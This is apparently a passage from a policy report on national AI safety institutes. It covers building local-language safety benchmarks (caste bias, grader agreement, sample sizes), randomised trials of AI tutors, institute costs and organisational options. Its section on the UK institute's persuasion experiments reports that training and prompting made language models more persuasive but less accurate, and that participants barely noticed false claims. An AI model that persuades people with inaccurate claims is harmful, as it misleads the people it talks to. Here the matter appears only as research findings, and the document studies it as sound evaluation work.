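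Safety tests can miss caste bias, more because of the subjects they cover than the languages they use. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open-source collection of six benchmarks, points out that the bias categories testers usually apply omit caste entirely. A model could be fluent in Hindi, refuse every request about weapons and still treat Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, as inferior. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured higher castes over Dalits and that DeepSeek V3 was skewed towards dominant groups such as Brahmins.

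Testers can look for caste bias in English too. *Indian-BhED* (2023) contains 229 examples about caste and religion in India, written in English so that Indian and American biases could be compared in the same language. An outside tester lacks the necessary knowledge of Indian society, and a translator alone cannot supply it.

### How to build a local test set

The first step is to collect test cases. *Indian-BhED* based its list of sentences on research on caste stereotypes and existing collections of hate speech, then revised the list after consulting three professors in India. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's team also drew on Indian forums, news coverage and rumours on messaging services. For a health or welfare service, complaints and anonymised messages would be a better starting point, because people rarely phrase a question as a researcher would.

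The next step is to write the prompts. Ideally, native speakers write them in the language being tested, with the names, laws, slang and spelling that users would expect. Translation is cheaper and makes languages easier to compare, but it passes on errors in the source text. Some of the Telugu prompts in the joint exercise were translated from English versions of Japanese prompts, so a mistake in the English would also have appeared in the Telugu. Even careful translations need checking. Reviewers of the South Asian test set replaced 28 of the 720 translated prompts they checked.

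A sensible compromise is to combine a core of carefully translated prompts with a second set that local people write from scratch. The institute should compare scores across languages only on the core, because a lower score on the local set might just mean that one country's writers set harder questions.

Native speakers then grade the answers, using written rules and examples. They should not know which model produced an answer or how an AI grader marked it. The Japanese team noted that human graders in the first exercise could see both, which may have influenced them. For the agent tests, the organisers kept the AI grades separate from the main grading sheet. The rules also have to cover awkward cases, such as an answer that warns the user and then explains how to commit a crime. Such answers were the most common reason that human graders and the AI grader disagreed.

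Finally, the team checks whether graders agree more often than they would by chance. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

This correction matters when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose two people each mark 95% of answers as safe. They would agree 90.5% of the time even if they assigned the marks at random. If they actually agree 94% of the time, kappa is only 0.37 (0.035 divided by 0.095), so their high rate of agreement is weak evidence that they recognise the same unsafe answers.

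Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had people grade 3,000 of the 60,000 answers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.64 between the AI grader and people and 0.67 between the human graders, so the AI agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another. But a kappa of 0.67 still means the human graders disagreed on many answers, and the average across 12 languages can look good even if the result in one of them is poor.

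### India's own test sets

Mayank Vatsa said that India had no AI safety benchmark of its own and complained that no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India, according to Business Standard.

Taken literally, the first complaint is wrong. In September 2026, the month before he spoke, researchers at his own institute, IIT Jodhpur, published a safety benchmark for Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi with colleagues at IIT Patna and King's College London (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, *IndicSafeEval*, 2026). Older datasets also cover Indian subjects, including *IndiBias* (2024), which measures social bias. *IndicGuard* (2026), released in June, provides a safety dataset for Indian languages, along with models that filter out harmful content.

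Some of these efforts are not Indian in the sense Vatsa probably meant. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri work for Oracle in the United States, and *Inspect India Evals* runs on the UK institute's software. Foreign software is not a serious drawback if Indian researchers choose the questions and grade the answers.

AI4Bharat (a research group at IIT Madras) and Josh Talks AI launched a larger Indian project on 4 August 2026: Voice of India, a platform for evaluating AI under Indian conditions. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) lists speech, language models, documents in Indian scripts, safety, cultural appropriateness and legal reasoning among the platform's subjects. Speech matters a great deal in India, where many people would rather talk to a service than type. A model that handles written Hindi well may still mishear a regional accent and answer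 the wrong question.

The platform's founders want governments and companies to use its results when deciding what to deploy. That would answer Vatsa's second complaint, about use, which is stronger than his claim that no benchmark exists. A test set changes little if developers ignore it and ministries buy products without checking the results. Instead of starting another benchmark, which would take longer, India's planned institute could choose a few of the existing sets, pay people to keep them up to date, and ask public buyers to require the results.

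### How many prompts, and whose grades

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a chatbot gives unsafe answers more often in Telugu than in English. The English rate is 2%, and the institute would want to know if the Telugu rate were 5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists. The standard approximation for the number of prompts in each language is:

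n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, counting gaps in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 585 prompts, the institute would expect about 12 unsafe answers in English and 29 in Telugu. With 100 prompts, it would expect about two and five, and would miss the gap about four times out of five. Several harm categories in the joint exercise had 100 prompts per language, enough to detect large gaps but too few to reliably detect one of this size.

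The prompts also need to differ in substance, since rewording 100 questions six times would provide less information than asking 600 separate ones. To test all 22 of India's official languages, the institute would have to grade 12,870 answers for each model, which makes using an AI grader tempting.

An AI grader can invent a gap, however. Suppose the true rate is 2% in both languages and the grader catches every unsafe answer. It also wrongly flags some safe answers, 1% of them in English and 5% in Telugu. The measured rates would be:

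- English: 2% + (1% × 98%) ≈ 3.0%
- Telugu: 2% + (5% × 98%) = 6.9%

The chatbot now appears more than twice as dangerous in Telugu, although it behaves the same in both languages. A larger sample would make the institute more confident in this false result. In this case, native speakers could correct the error with little work by reading the answers the grader flags. The grader would flag about 40 of the 585 Telugu answers, and native speakers would find only about 12 of those unsafe.

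An AI grader can hide a real gap by missing unacceptable answers. In Japan's part of the joint exercise, the grader marked 41 of one model's 400 answers as unacceptable, a failure rate of about 10%. People marked the same 41 and another 40, a rate of about 20%. Reading only the flagged answers would not have revealed the other 40, so people also have to check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed.

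These errors seem to be largest in the languages where good evidence is scarcest. In the agent tests, the two AI graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute therefore has to measure its grader's mistakes separately in each language before it reports that a model is less safe in one language than in another.

### Which tests need local institutions

| Test | Who could run it | What local people contribute |
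|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary harmful requests | Developers before each release, or several institutes together | Checks on translations and grades |
| Requests about weapons or serious cyberattacks | Developers and institutes with secure facilities | A few vetted native speakers |
| Harms particular to a society, such as caste abuse | Anyone, once the test set exists | The cases, the prompts and the definition of harm |
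| Meaning in a particular service, such as maternal health | A local institute or university, with the buyer | Knowledge of users, staff and the way the service works |

Developers should do most of the testing of refusals, because they can fix what they find and can test before release. In the New Delhi commitments, leading companies promised to work together on evaluation in more languages. Doing this at scale is difficult. At the February launch, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton asked how companies could extend careful, community-led tests to thousands of languages and keep repeating them. Shared translations and software would help. Outsiders would still need to repeat some of the tests, since companies have an interest in good results.

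A shared test can leave some participants with little control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of all ten members in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute graded Kiswahili answers in one exercise and wrote ten tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, for the next. There is no record that it ran a model in either. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part does not give an institute the ability to evaluate AI independently, and they want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work.

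Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either, so poverty alone does not explain Kenya's limited role. Canada supplied the Telugu analysis for the first multilingual exercise, while India was not a member. A Telugu speaker in Canada can judge whether a model has refused a request, but is less able to judge how a farmer in Andhra Pradesh would interpret its advice.

Letting one team run the models in a joint test keeps conditions the same across languages and saves small institutes money. It becomes a problem when a developer updates the model and a small institute can't repeat the test. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. The institute may not need much computing power, since one South African team built and ran a language benchmark on university hardware and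 rented machines without outside funding, though that team relied on volunteers to label the data.

A local institution's most valuable assets are its test cases, graders and freedom to publish, rather than its computers. Neighbouring countries can share some of these assets. For example, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could use the same Kiswahili test of which requests a chatbot refuses, but each would need its own test of whether the chatbot sends patients to a clinic that is open and can treat them.

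## Whether an institute can measure AI's effects by experiment

Graders can judge whether a chatbot gives a Telugu-speaking patient safe advice, but not whether she is healthier six months later or whether her children learn more with an AI tutor. To answer such questions, researchers have to compare people who use a system with similar people who don't, and it is hard to be sure that the two groups are similar.

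Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, illustrates the difficulty. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it during the 2025–26 school year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. But the pupils who practised more may have been keener on maths, and might have done better anyway.

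In a randomised field experiment, researchers deal with this problem by assigning people, schools, clinics or offices at random to use an AI system or not. If there are enough of them, the two groups will start out alike in motivation, income, earlier results and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the AI system is the most likely cause.

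### Designing a trial

Suppose a state education department is deciding whether to buy an AI maths tutor and asks its national institute for evidence. The institute first has to turn the request into a question that fits the decision, such as whether offering the tutor in two maths lessons a week would raise pupils' scores by the end of the school year, compared with the lessons they have now. If the schools already use practice software, the department needs to know what the AI adds to it.

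Next, the institute chooses whether to assign individual pupils, classes or whole schools to each group. Assigning individual pupils would require the fewest pupils, but friends in different groups would share the tutor, and a teacher could hardly give half a class a different lesson. Assigning whole schools avoids these problems but requires far more pupils. Assigning classes is a compromise, although a teacher with classes in both groups may carry methods from one to the other.

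The outcome should be something the department cares about and the company cannot influence, such as a maths exam that outsiders write and mark without knowing which schools had the tutor. Staff should also record how much pupils use the tutor, since low use is a common reason for a poor result. But the main analysis should compare the whole group with access, including pupils who never opened the tutor, with the whole group without it. Researchers call this an "intention-to-treat" analysis. Leaving out the non-users would bring back the problem with Goblins.

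Before the trial starts, the institute publishes the question, the main outcome and the planned analysis in a public registry. Pre-registration makes it harder for researchers to measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that looks best. AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring* describes a planned trial in Tennessee in which researchers would randomly choose one or two grades in each school to receive the programme. Registration also lets readers see which planned results are missing. When Oreopoulos and Low (2026) reported on that trial in August 2026, in *One Click Away*, they noted that results from the state's annual maths exam, which they had registered as another main outcome, were not yet final.

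An independent ethics committee also reviews the plan, including how the researchers will obtain consent, protect pupils' data and stop the trial if the tutor does harm. The objection that half the schools go without something useful is weaker when nobody knows whether the tutor works, or when the department can't afford devices for every school in the first year. A lottery is then a fair way to decide which schools get the tutor first.

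Finally, the institute tests the pupils again some months after the trial, because a lasting gain is worth much more to the department than one that fades by the next school year.

### How many schools the trial needs

The institute also has to decide how small an effect it wants to be able to detect. Suppose the department would buy the tutor for a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil to about the 58th percentile. As in the language tests, the institute wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it assigned pupils singly, the number in each group, or "arm", would be:

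n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

Assigning whole schools changes the calculation, because pupils in the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods and tend to have similar scores. A second pupil from the same school therefore adds less information than a pupil from a different one. Suppose the trial includes 40 pupils per school, and 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools (a within-school correlation of 0.15). The required sample then grows by a factor of:

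1 + 39 × 0.15 = 6.85

Each arm now needs about 2,685 pupils, or 68 schools, so the whole trial needs 136 schools. Testing more pupils in each school would hardly help, because even with 80 per school the institute would need 63 schools per arm.

Earlier exam results help more, because researchers can use them to adjust for differences that existed before the trial. If these results explained half of the variation in scores, both within and between schools, 34 schools per arm would be enough. The institute could also compare classes or grades within the same schools, if it could stop the tutor from spreading from one class or grade to another.

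Small effects take large samples to detect, and halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. A trial of 136 schools would detect a true gain of 0.07 standard deviations only about one time in six. An institute that reported "no effect" after such a trial would mislead the department unless it also said how large an effect the trial might have missed.

### The UK institute's persuasion experiments

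The UK institute's studies of political persuasion are the clearest case of a safety institute experimenting on how AI affects people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers concluded that these methods were likely to matter more than larger models or messages tailored to the individual.

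The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that where the methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. The finding on tailored messages is less settled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a second project, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four pre-registered experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted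 14 minutes, and the researchers did not reveal whether the other party was human. Participants then rated the position again.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers, representative of the UK | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament for online workers | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
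| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |

To test why AI did better, the researchers also limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, and it then only tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI had made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so the lead probably came from the amount of information. Accuracy seemed to matter little to participants, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other party had made things up.

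In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants to repeat their ratings, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments did so, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A minister who had read only the first results, in June, could have greatly overestimated how much a single conversation changes people's views. But people may talk to chatbots many times, and the experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

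The setting also limits what the experiments show. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger. Few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a political chatbot, and a friend or a doctor might persuade them more effectively than an AI or a canvasser. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive AI can be when people pay attention to it, not how far it is changing opinion in Britain.

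This kind of experiment suits a safety institute because it needs no permission from a school or hospital. The UK institute funded the work and ran it with researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. An Oxford ethics committee and the institute's own research board approved it. Paying participants was also cheap. They received about £12 an hour, so if each of the 18,978 conversations took 20 minutes, including its questions, their pay came to around £76,000, excluding persuaders' fees and staff salaries. The last conversations took place on 13 May 2026, and the paper came out in June.

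### AI tutors in three school systems

Trials in schools are slower and harder to control. Three reports published in 2026 reached very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the British organisation Fab AI, describes their trial of Gemini's Guided Learning feature in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the practice website Khan Academy, in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied an AI assistant at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026).

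| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 48 classes in 12 schools | 53 grade groups in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Main result, in standard deviations | +0.26 in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths | −0.37 in final grades, among sections of the same course |
| Use of the AI | 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours | The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students tried it |
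| Money and staff | Gates Foundation and Google.org; Google staff among the authors | A private foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research network J-PAL | University staff, including the provost, studied the university's own tool |

The Sierra Leone result is promising but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. Without adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores, the estimate falls to 0.22 and is no longer statistically significant. Only grade 8 pupils gained, while those in grade 7 did slightly worse than their comparison group. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most, so the tutor could widen the gap between strong and weak pupils. The trial was also small. Given its margin of error, it had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.2, and small trials that do detect an effect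 tend to overstate it.

The Tennessee trial was longer and more precise. Pupils who had fallen behind in maths used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions, while other grades kept their usual lessons, often with different software. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI, and the results could be explained without any effect from the tutor. Pupils rarely asked the tutor for help. The median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

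The Tennessee figure falls inside the Sierra Leone confidence interval, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The lessons also differed. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a class discussion afterwards, so pupils could hardly avoid using the tutor. Pupils with Khanmigo got help only if they asked for it.

The Maryland result is harder to believe. If the whole fall in grades had come from the 15% of students who tried the assistant, each of them would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to drop from the middle of a class almost to the bottom. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) makes a similar objection and notes that only two instructors ended the term with the tool in tutoring mode, while the others left it set to give direct answers.

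Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports an estimated fall of 0.29 across all courses, with weaker statistical support. The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, perhaps by making them think other chatbots were acceptable too. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or grading could also be large. This makes course grades a risky outcome to use, and a common exam would have been better.

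*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a later trial with a contrasting result. The trial included 7,200 students over three semesters. Students learned more with AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes, although their engagement did not change. A ministry therefore can't treat "AI tutoring" as one product with one effect.

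Research in developing countries suggests that support for teachers and pupils may matter as much as software. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports a field experiment in 83 residential government schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, and the researchers tested whether more structured support would increase its use and raise learning. They found large gains, apparently without generative AI. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

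### Who paid, and why it matters

A company that pays for a trial can influence the result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the product, the country and the conditions. In Sierra Leone, every school had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. A state that bought Gemini without this help might see a smaller gain. The company can also choose which results to emphasize. The summary of the Google report gives the overall gain and the larger estimate for pupils who completed 12 hours, while the results by grade are in the appendix.

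Google and Fab AI did take useful precautions. They pre-registered the trial, had an outside firm write and score the tests, and published the results that weaken their case. They also disclosed that they had dropped a planned analysis of individual maths topics because the test had too few questions on each.

Independent funding does not prevent selective emphasis once a paper is public. Khan Academy gave the Tennessee researchers data and advice but did not design or run their trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, which is the paper's estimate of the effect of a full year of active participation. A school district deciding whether to offer the programme should pay more attention to the estimate of 0.06 to 0.08, which also includes pupils who had since left the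 remedial sessions.

The University of Maryland had an interest in a good result for its own tool, but its staff published a bad one. Before the trial, the official in charge of the pilot said in the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* that the "anecdotal reports have been pretty good". The provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for the trial before any release to all 40,000 students. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university was still holding back a wider release in October 2026. Even a disputed result can therefore affect a decision if the person who asked for it also controls the release.

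### Whether results arrive in time

AI models change faster than schools do. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o in autumn 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6. In Sierra Leone, an update replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of lessons. Data collection ended on 10 December 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry, but the report is dated 15 May 2026. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result on 9 June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, eight months after the first lessons.

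Some findings go out of date faster than others. An estimate of how often a tutor makes mistakes may be out of date within months. Pupils' reluctance to ask for help will probably last longer, because a more capable tutor can't help pupils who ignore it. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, instead of waiting for a click, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils used it. Khan Academy later redesigned the service to activate the tutor throughout practice, but the trial cannot show whether that worked.

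Researchers can also test a service with its normal updates, as Google and Fab AI did. The result then shows what a school would get over a term, although researchers can't tell which version of the model caused the effect. A result after eight months is still useful to a department that signs a three-year contract, provided the department can end the contract early.

Shorter trials give results sooner but may mislead. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect was gone within months. An institute could publish early results marked as provisional and commit to a later follow-up, so that ministers have some evidence to use and know when to expect a better answer.

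### Harms that a trial will miss

Experiments are good at finding common harms of moderate size. In one of the first randomised trials of AI in classrooms, researchers gave some teachers an AI assistant. FutureEd reports that these teachers' pupils felt less motivated to learn, and that those whose teachers were already weak also scored lower on final exams. Incident reports would have missed these harms, because no single lesson would have seemed worth reporting.

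Rare harms are much harder to detect. Suppose one pregnant woman in 1,000 comes to serious harm because she seeks care too late, and a faulty chatbot doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 23,500 women in each arm if they assigned women individually, and more if they assigned whole clinics. In a trial of 2,000 women split evenly between the arms, they would expect one case without the chatbot and two with it, too small a difference to show that the chatbot caused harm.

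For such harms, an institute has to rely on pre-launch tests, incident reports and clinic records. Nobody can ethically run an experiment on the gravest dangers under real conditions, such as giving people help with a biological weapon to see how many succeed.

### What an institute could add

Development economists already run trials like these. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials on poverty, helped fund the Tennessee study. J-PAL's *It Takes a Village (Plus AI)* proposes a large trial of a programme that combines remote human tutors with an AI-powered dashboard. A safety institute with a few dozen staff should not build a rival field team. It would contribute by choosing neglected questions, negotiating access and making results easier to compare, while universities did most of the fieldwork.

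The three tutoring trials used different outcomes, comparison lessons and measures of use, so nobody can say how much of the difference in their results comes from the tutors. An institute could start by publishing a short standard that asks every team to record the model version, measure use in the same way, report results for weaker pupils separately and test again after a fixed time. Where possible, one group should get the same software without the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison in a separate trial with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district.

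The district hosted several trials, which suggests that an institute could save time by signing a standing agreement with a group of schools or clinics and running a series of experiments there. Each year it would randomly assign the newest version of a product to some of them, without having to recruit and collect earlier scores from scratch. But pupils would carry over what they learned with the previous year's tutor, and once every school had received a product, no comparison group would remain for measuring long-term effects.

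Frequent checking also makes false positives more likely. If researchers look at the accumulating data five times and apply the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Before the trial begins, they need to set a stricter threshold for early results.

Access to public services is probably an institute's greatest advantage over a university. A ministry that is about to introduce a tool in stages can choose the order by lottery, which costs little if someone suggests it early enough. The ministry may also already have the outcome data. In Tennessee, the district tested all pupils three times a year, so the researchers did not have to organise exams. An institute inside government can ask for such records across many services, although it still needs a legal basis and strong privacy protection.

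As with other politically sensitive studies, the institute should settle its right to publish before the trial starts. The agreement should cover null results, in which researchers find no clear effect. A null result from the 136-school trial would still be informative. If the estimated gain were zero, the confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to +0.14 standard deviations, so the department could rule out the 0.2 gain it wanted to see before paying for the tutor.

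## Whether each country needs its own institute

An institute inside government can ask ministries for school records or persuade them to introduce a new tool by lottery. A health ministry or a statistics office could do the same, so this advantage alone doesn't justify a new organisation. Sceptics think many countries would do better without one.

### The sceptics' case

The Indian sceptics in Chaudhuri's account included policymakers and industry representatives. They feared that an institute would be one more regulator for businesses to deal with in an already crowded field. If its role overlapped with the ministries', companies might have to answer the same questions twice without knowing which body had the final say.

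Chaudhuri attributes much of this doubt to a belief that existing institutes are essentially rule-making bodies. The British and American institutes have no regulatory powers, but the fear that an institute could be a first step to regulation has some basis. The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law. Britain founded its institute as a research body in 2023, and three years later ministers proposed a power to inspect AI companies. People who want stronger AI laws would see such a step as an advantage.

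The sceptics also have some grounds for suspecting Western influence, since diplomacy plays a part in these decisions. Germany's decision to found an institute in June 2026, for example, implements a commitment it made at the Seoul summit. A government that mainly wants to keep a diplomatic promise may give its institute a name and a seat at meetings but few staff.

The cost argument is stronger in poorer countries. Chaudhuri reports that negotiators at the Global Partnership on AI, which India chaired from late 2022, considered access to computing power at least as important as safety. Engineers are also scarce. In a country with a dozen AI specialists, an institute that hired six would leave only six to teach or build tools for clinics.

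Another objection, raised in *Towards tech self determination*, is that an African institute would lend legitimacy to corporate plans. Brazil and Chile have put AI laws first, which suggests that they see institutes as less urgent, not that they oppose them. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe", according to Digital Watch. If he is right, a country may gain more from a law with penalties than from another team of testers.

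Most of these objections are to creating a new organisation, not to the work it would do. A ministry that buys a chatbot for pregnant women needs somebody to test it, whoever employs the testers. The objections are therefore strongest where a capable regulator or university could take on the work, or where the government buys very little AI.

### What existing institutes cost

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK institute's funding at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Bitkom, a German digital industry association, puts the institute's staff at more than 250 in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), while Japan's status report gives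 a figure of about 200.

The US figure in the table below comes from ABC News, and the Canadian and EU budgets come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations.

| Body | Funding | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million a year, before the new money | 200 to 250 |
| US centre | $10 million a year | 60 |
| Canada's institute | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years | Unclear |
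| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Grant of 50 million Singapore dollars since 2022 | Unclear |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear | 30 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | More than 125, of whom 40 work on safety |
| India's planned institute | No separate budget announced | None announced |

These sums are not fully comparable, because some are annual budgets and others are one-off grants, and they pay for different things. The UK's AI Security Institute has 250 staff, so its budget comes to about £264,000 per employee, but part of the money goes on computing and outside research. The institute puts its grant funding alone at more than £15 million.

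### What a modest programme would cost

A developing country could do useful work for much less. Suppose it wants a team that tests released models and public-sector products in four languages, advises ministries on what to buy, and runs one field experiment a year. The estimate below uses illustrative prices, which each government would have to replace with its own.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost a year |
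|---|---|---|
| Pay | Eight technical staff at $60,000 each and four others at $40,000, including taxes and pensions | $640,000 |
| Office, equipment, legal advice and travel | 25% of pay | $160,000 |
| Computing | 20 agent tests at $850 each, and eight rented graphics processors for 5,000 hours at $2 an hour each | $97,000 |
| Native speakers | 600 prompts in each of four languages, at 20 minutes a prompt; ten systems tested, with two people grading each answer for three minutes; $10 an hour | $32,000 |
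| Field experiment | 68 schools with 40 pupils each, half of them using an AI tutor | $436,000 |
| Reserve for unexpected costs | 10% of the items above | $136,000 |
| Total | | About $1.5 million |

The $850 is the UK institute's estimate for ten runs of its simulated attack on a company network. The experiment has enough schools to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, provided that earlier exam results explain half of the variation in scores. Its cost consists of:

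- $54,400 for testing 2,720 pupils twice, at $10 a test;
- $136,000 for 20 tablets in each of the 34 schools with the tutor, at $200 a tablet;
- $27,200 for software, at $20 for each pupil who uses it;
- $68,000 for technical support, at $2,000 for each school with the tutor;
- $150,000 for a university research team.

The total is 15% of the US centre's budget and about 2% of the UK institute's. It depends most on pay, and would rise to nearly $2.2 million if the technical staff cost twice as much. Without the field experiment, it would fall to about $1 million. Grading in four languages costs less than one engineer, so leaving out native speakers would save a government very little.

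This programme would not include secure facilities for weapons tests, and it assumes no access to models before release.

Whether $1.5 million is worth spending depends partly on how much the government spends on AI. If ministries spend $30 million a year on AI products, the institute would pay for itself by keeping 5% of that from being wasted. If they spend $3 million, it would have to save half. This calculation leaves out harm to patients and pupils, and preventing that harm could justify the cost even where spending is low. But a country near the lower figure should first look for a cheaper arrangement.

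### Sharing the work or using existing bodies

| Option | Cost | Access | Independence | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Highest for a single country | Can request records from ministries and sign agreements with other states | Depends on its legal basis and budget | Good if it hires local experts and graders |
| Unit in a regulator | Lower, with shared offices and lawyers | May use the regulator's right to records, though developers may share less voluntarily | Shares the regulator's legal protection and its political pressures | Strong in the regulator's own sector |
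| Unit in a university | Lower, with existing researchers | Needs permission to use official records | More freedom to publish, but often relies on grants | Strong in the subjects and languages its researchers know |
| Regional body | Shared among members | More bargaining power with developers, but needs records from each member | One government cannot easily close it, but members may block criticism | Uneven across countries |
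| Research network | Lowest for governments | Mostly public sources and partners' data | Independent of ministries, but not of donors | Strong where its partners work |

The evidence on using an existing organisation is mixed. The Centre for Future Generations found that the British taskforce published its first progress report and hired leading researchers within 81 days. The EU AI Office, which grew out of existing structures, still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit after 104 days. But Singapore also used an existing centre, and it had tested a frontier model by 2024. This difference may be because Singapore's centre already did research, while the AI Office also had a new law to enforce.

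A regional body makes most sense for work that neighbouring countries would otherwise repeat. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, many of them spoken in more than one country, and no national institute could cover them all. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said at the New Delhi meeting that her organisation was working on 50. If ten countries equally split the cost of a programme twice the size of the one above, each would pay $300,000 a year.

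Segun and colleagues proposed a continent-wide institute for Africa. Southeast Asian governments have favoured a looser arrangement, an AI safety network under the regional organisation ASEAN. Officials from developing countries also discussed collective action at the New Delhi summit. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a summary from the Indian government's e-governance division, presents collective action as a way to avoid simply accepting other countries' rules.

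But a regional body may neglect dangers that affect only one of its members. Pralle and colleagues make this argument for a German institute alongside the EU AI Office. The EU defines systemic risk in terms of significant effects on the whole European market, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The same problem could arise in Africa, where a failure that ruined a small island's only bank might barely affect continental statistics.

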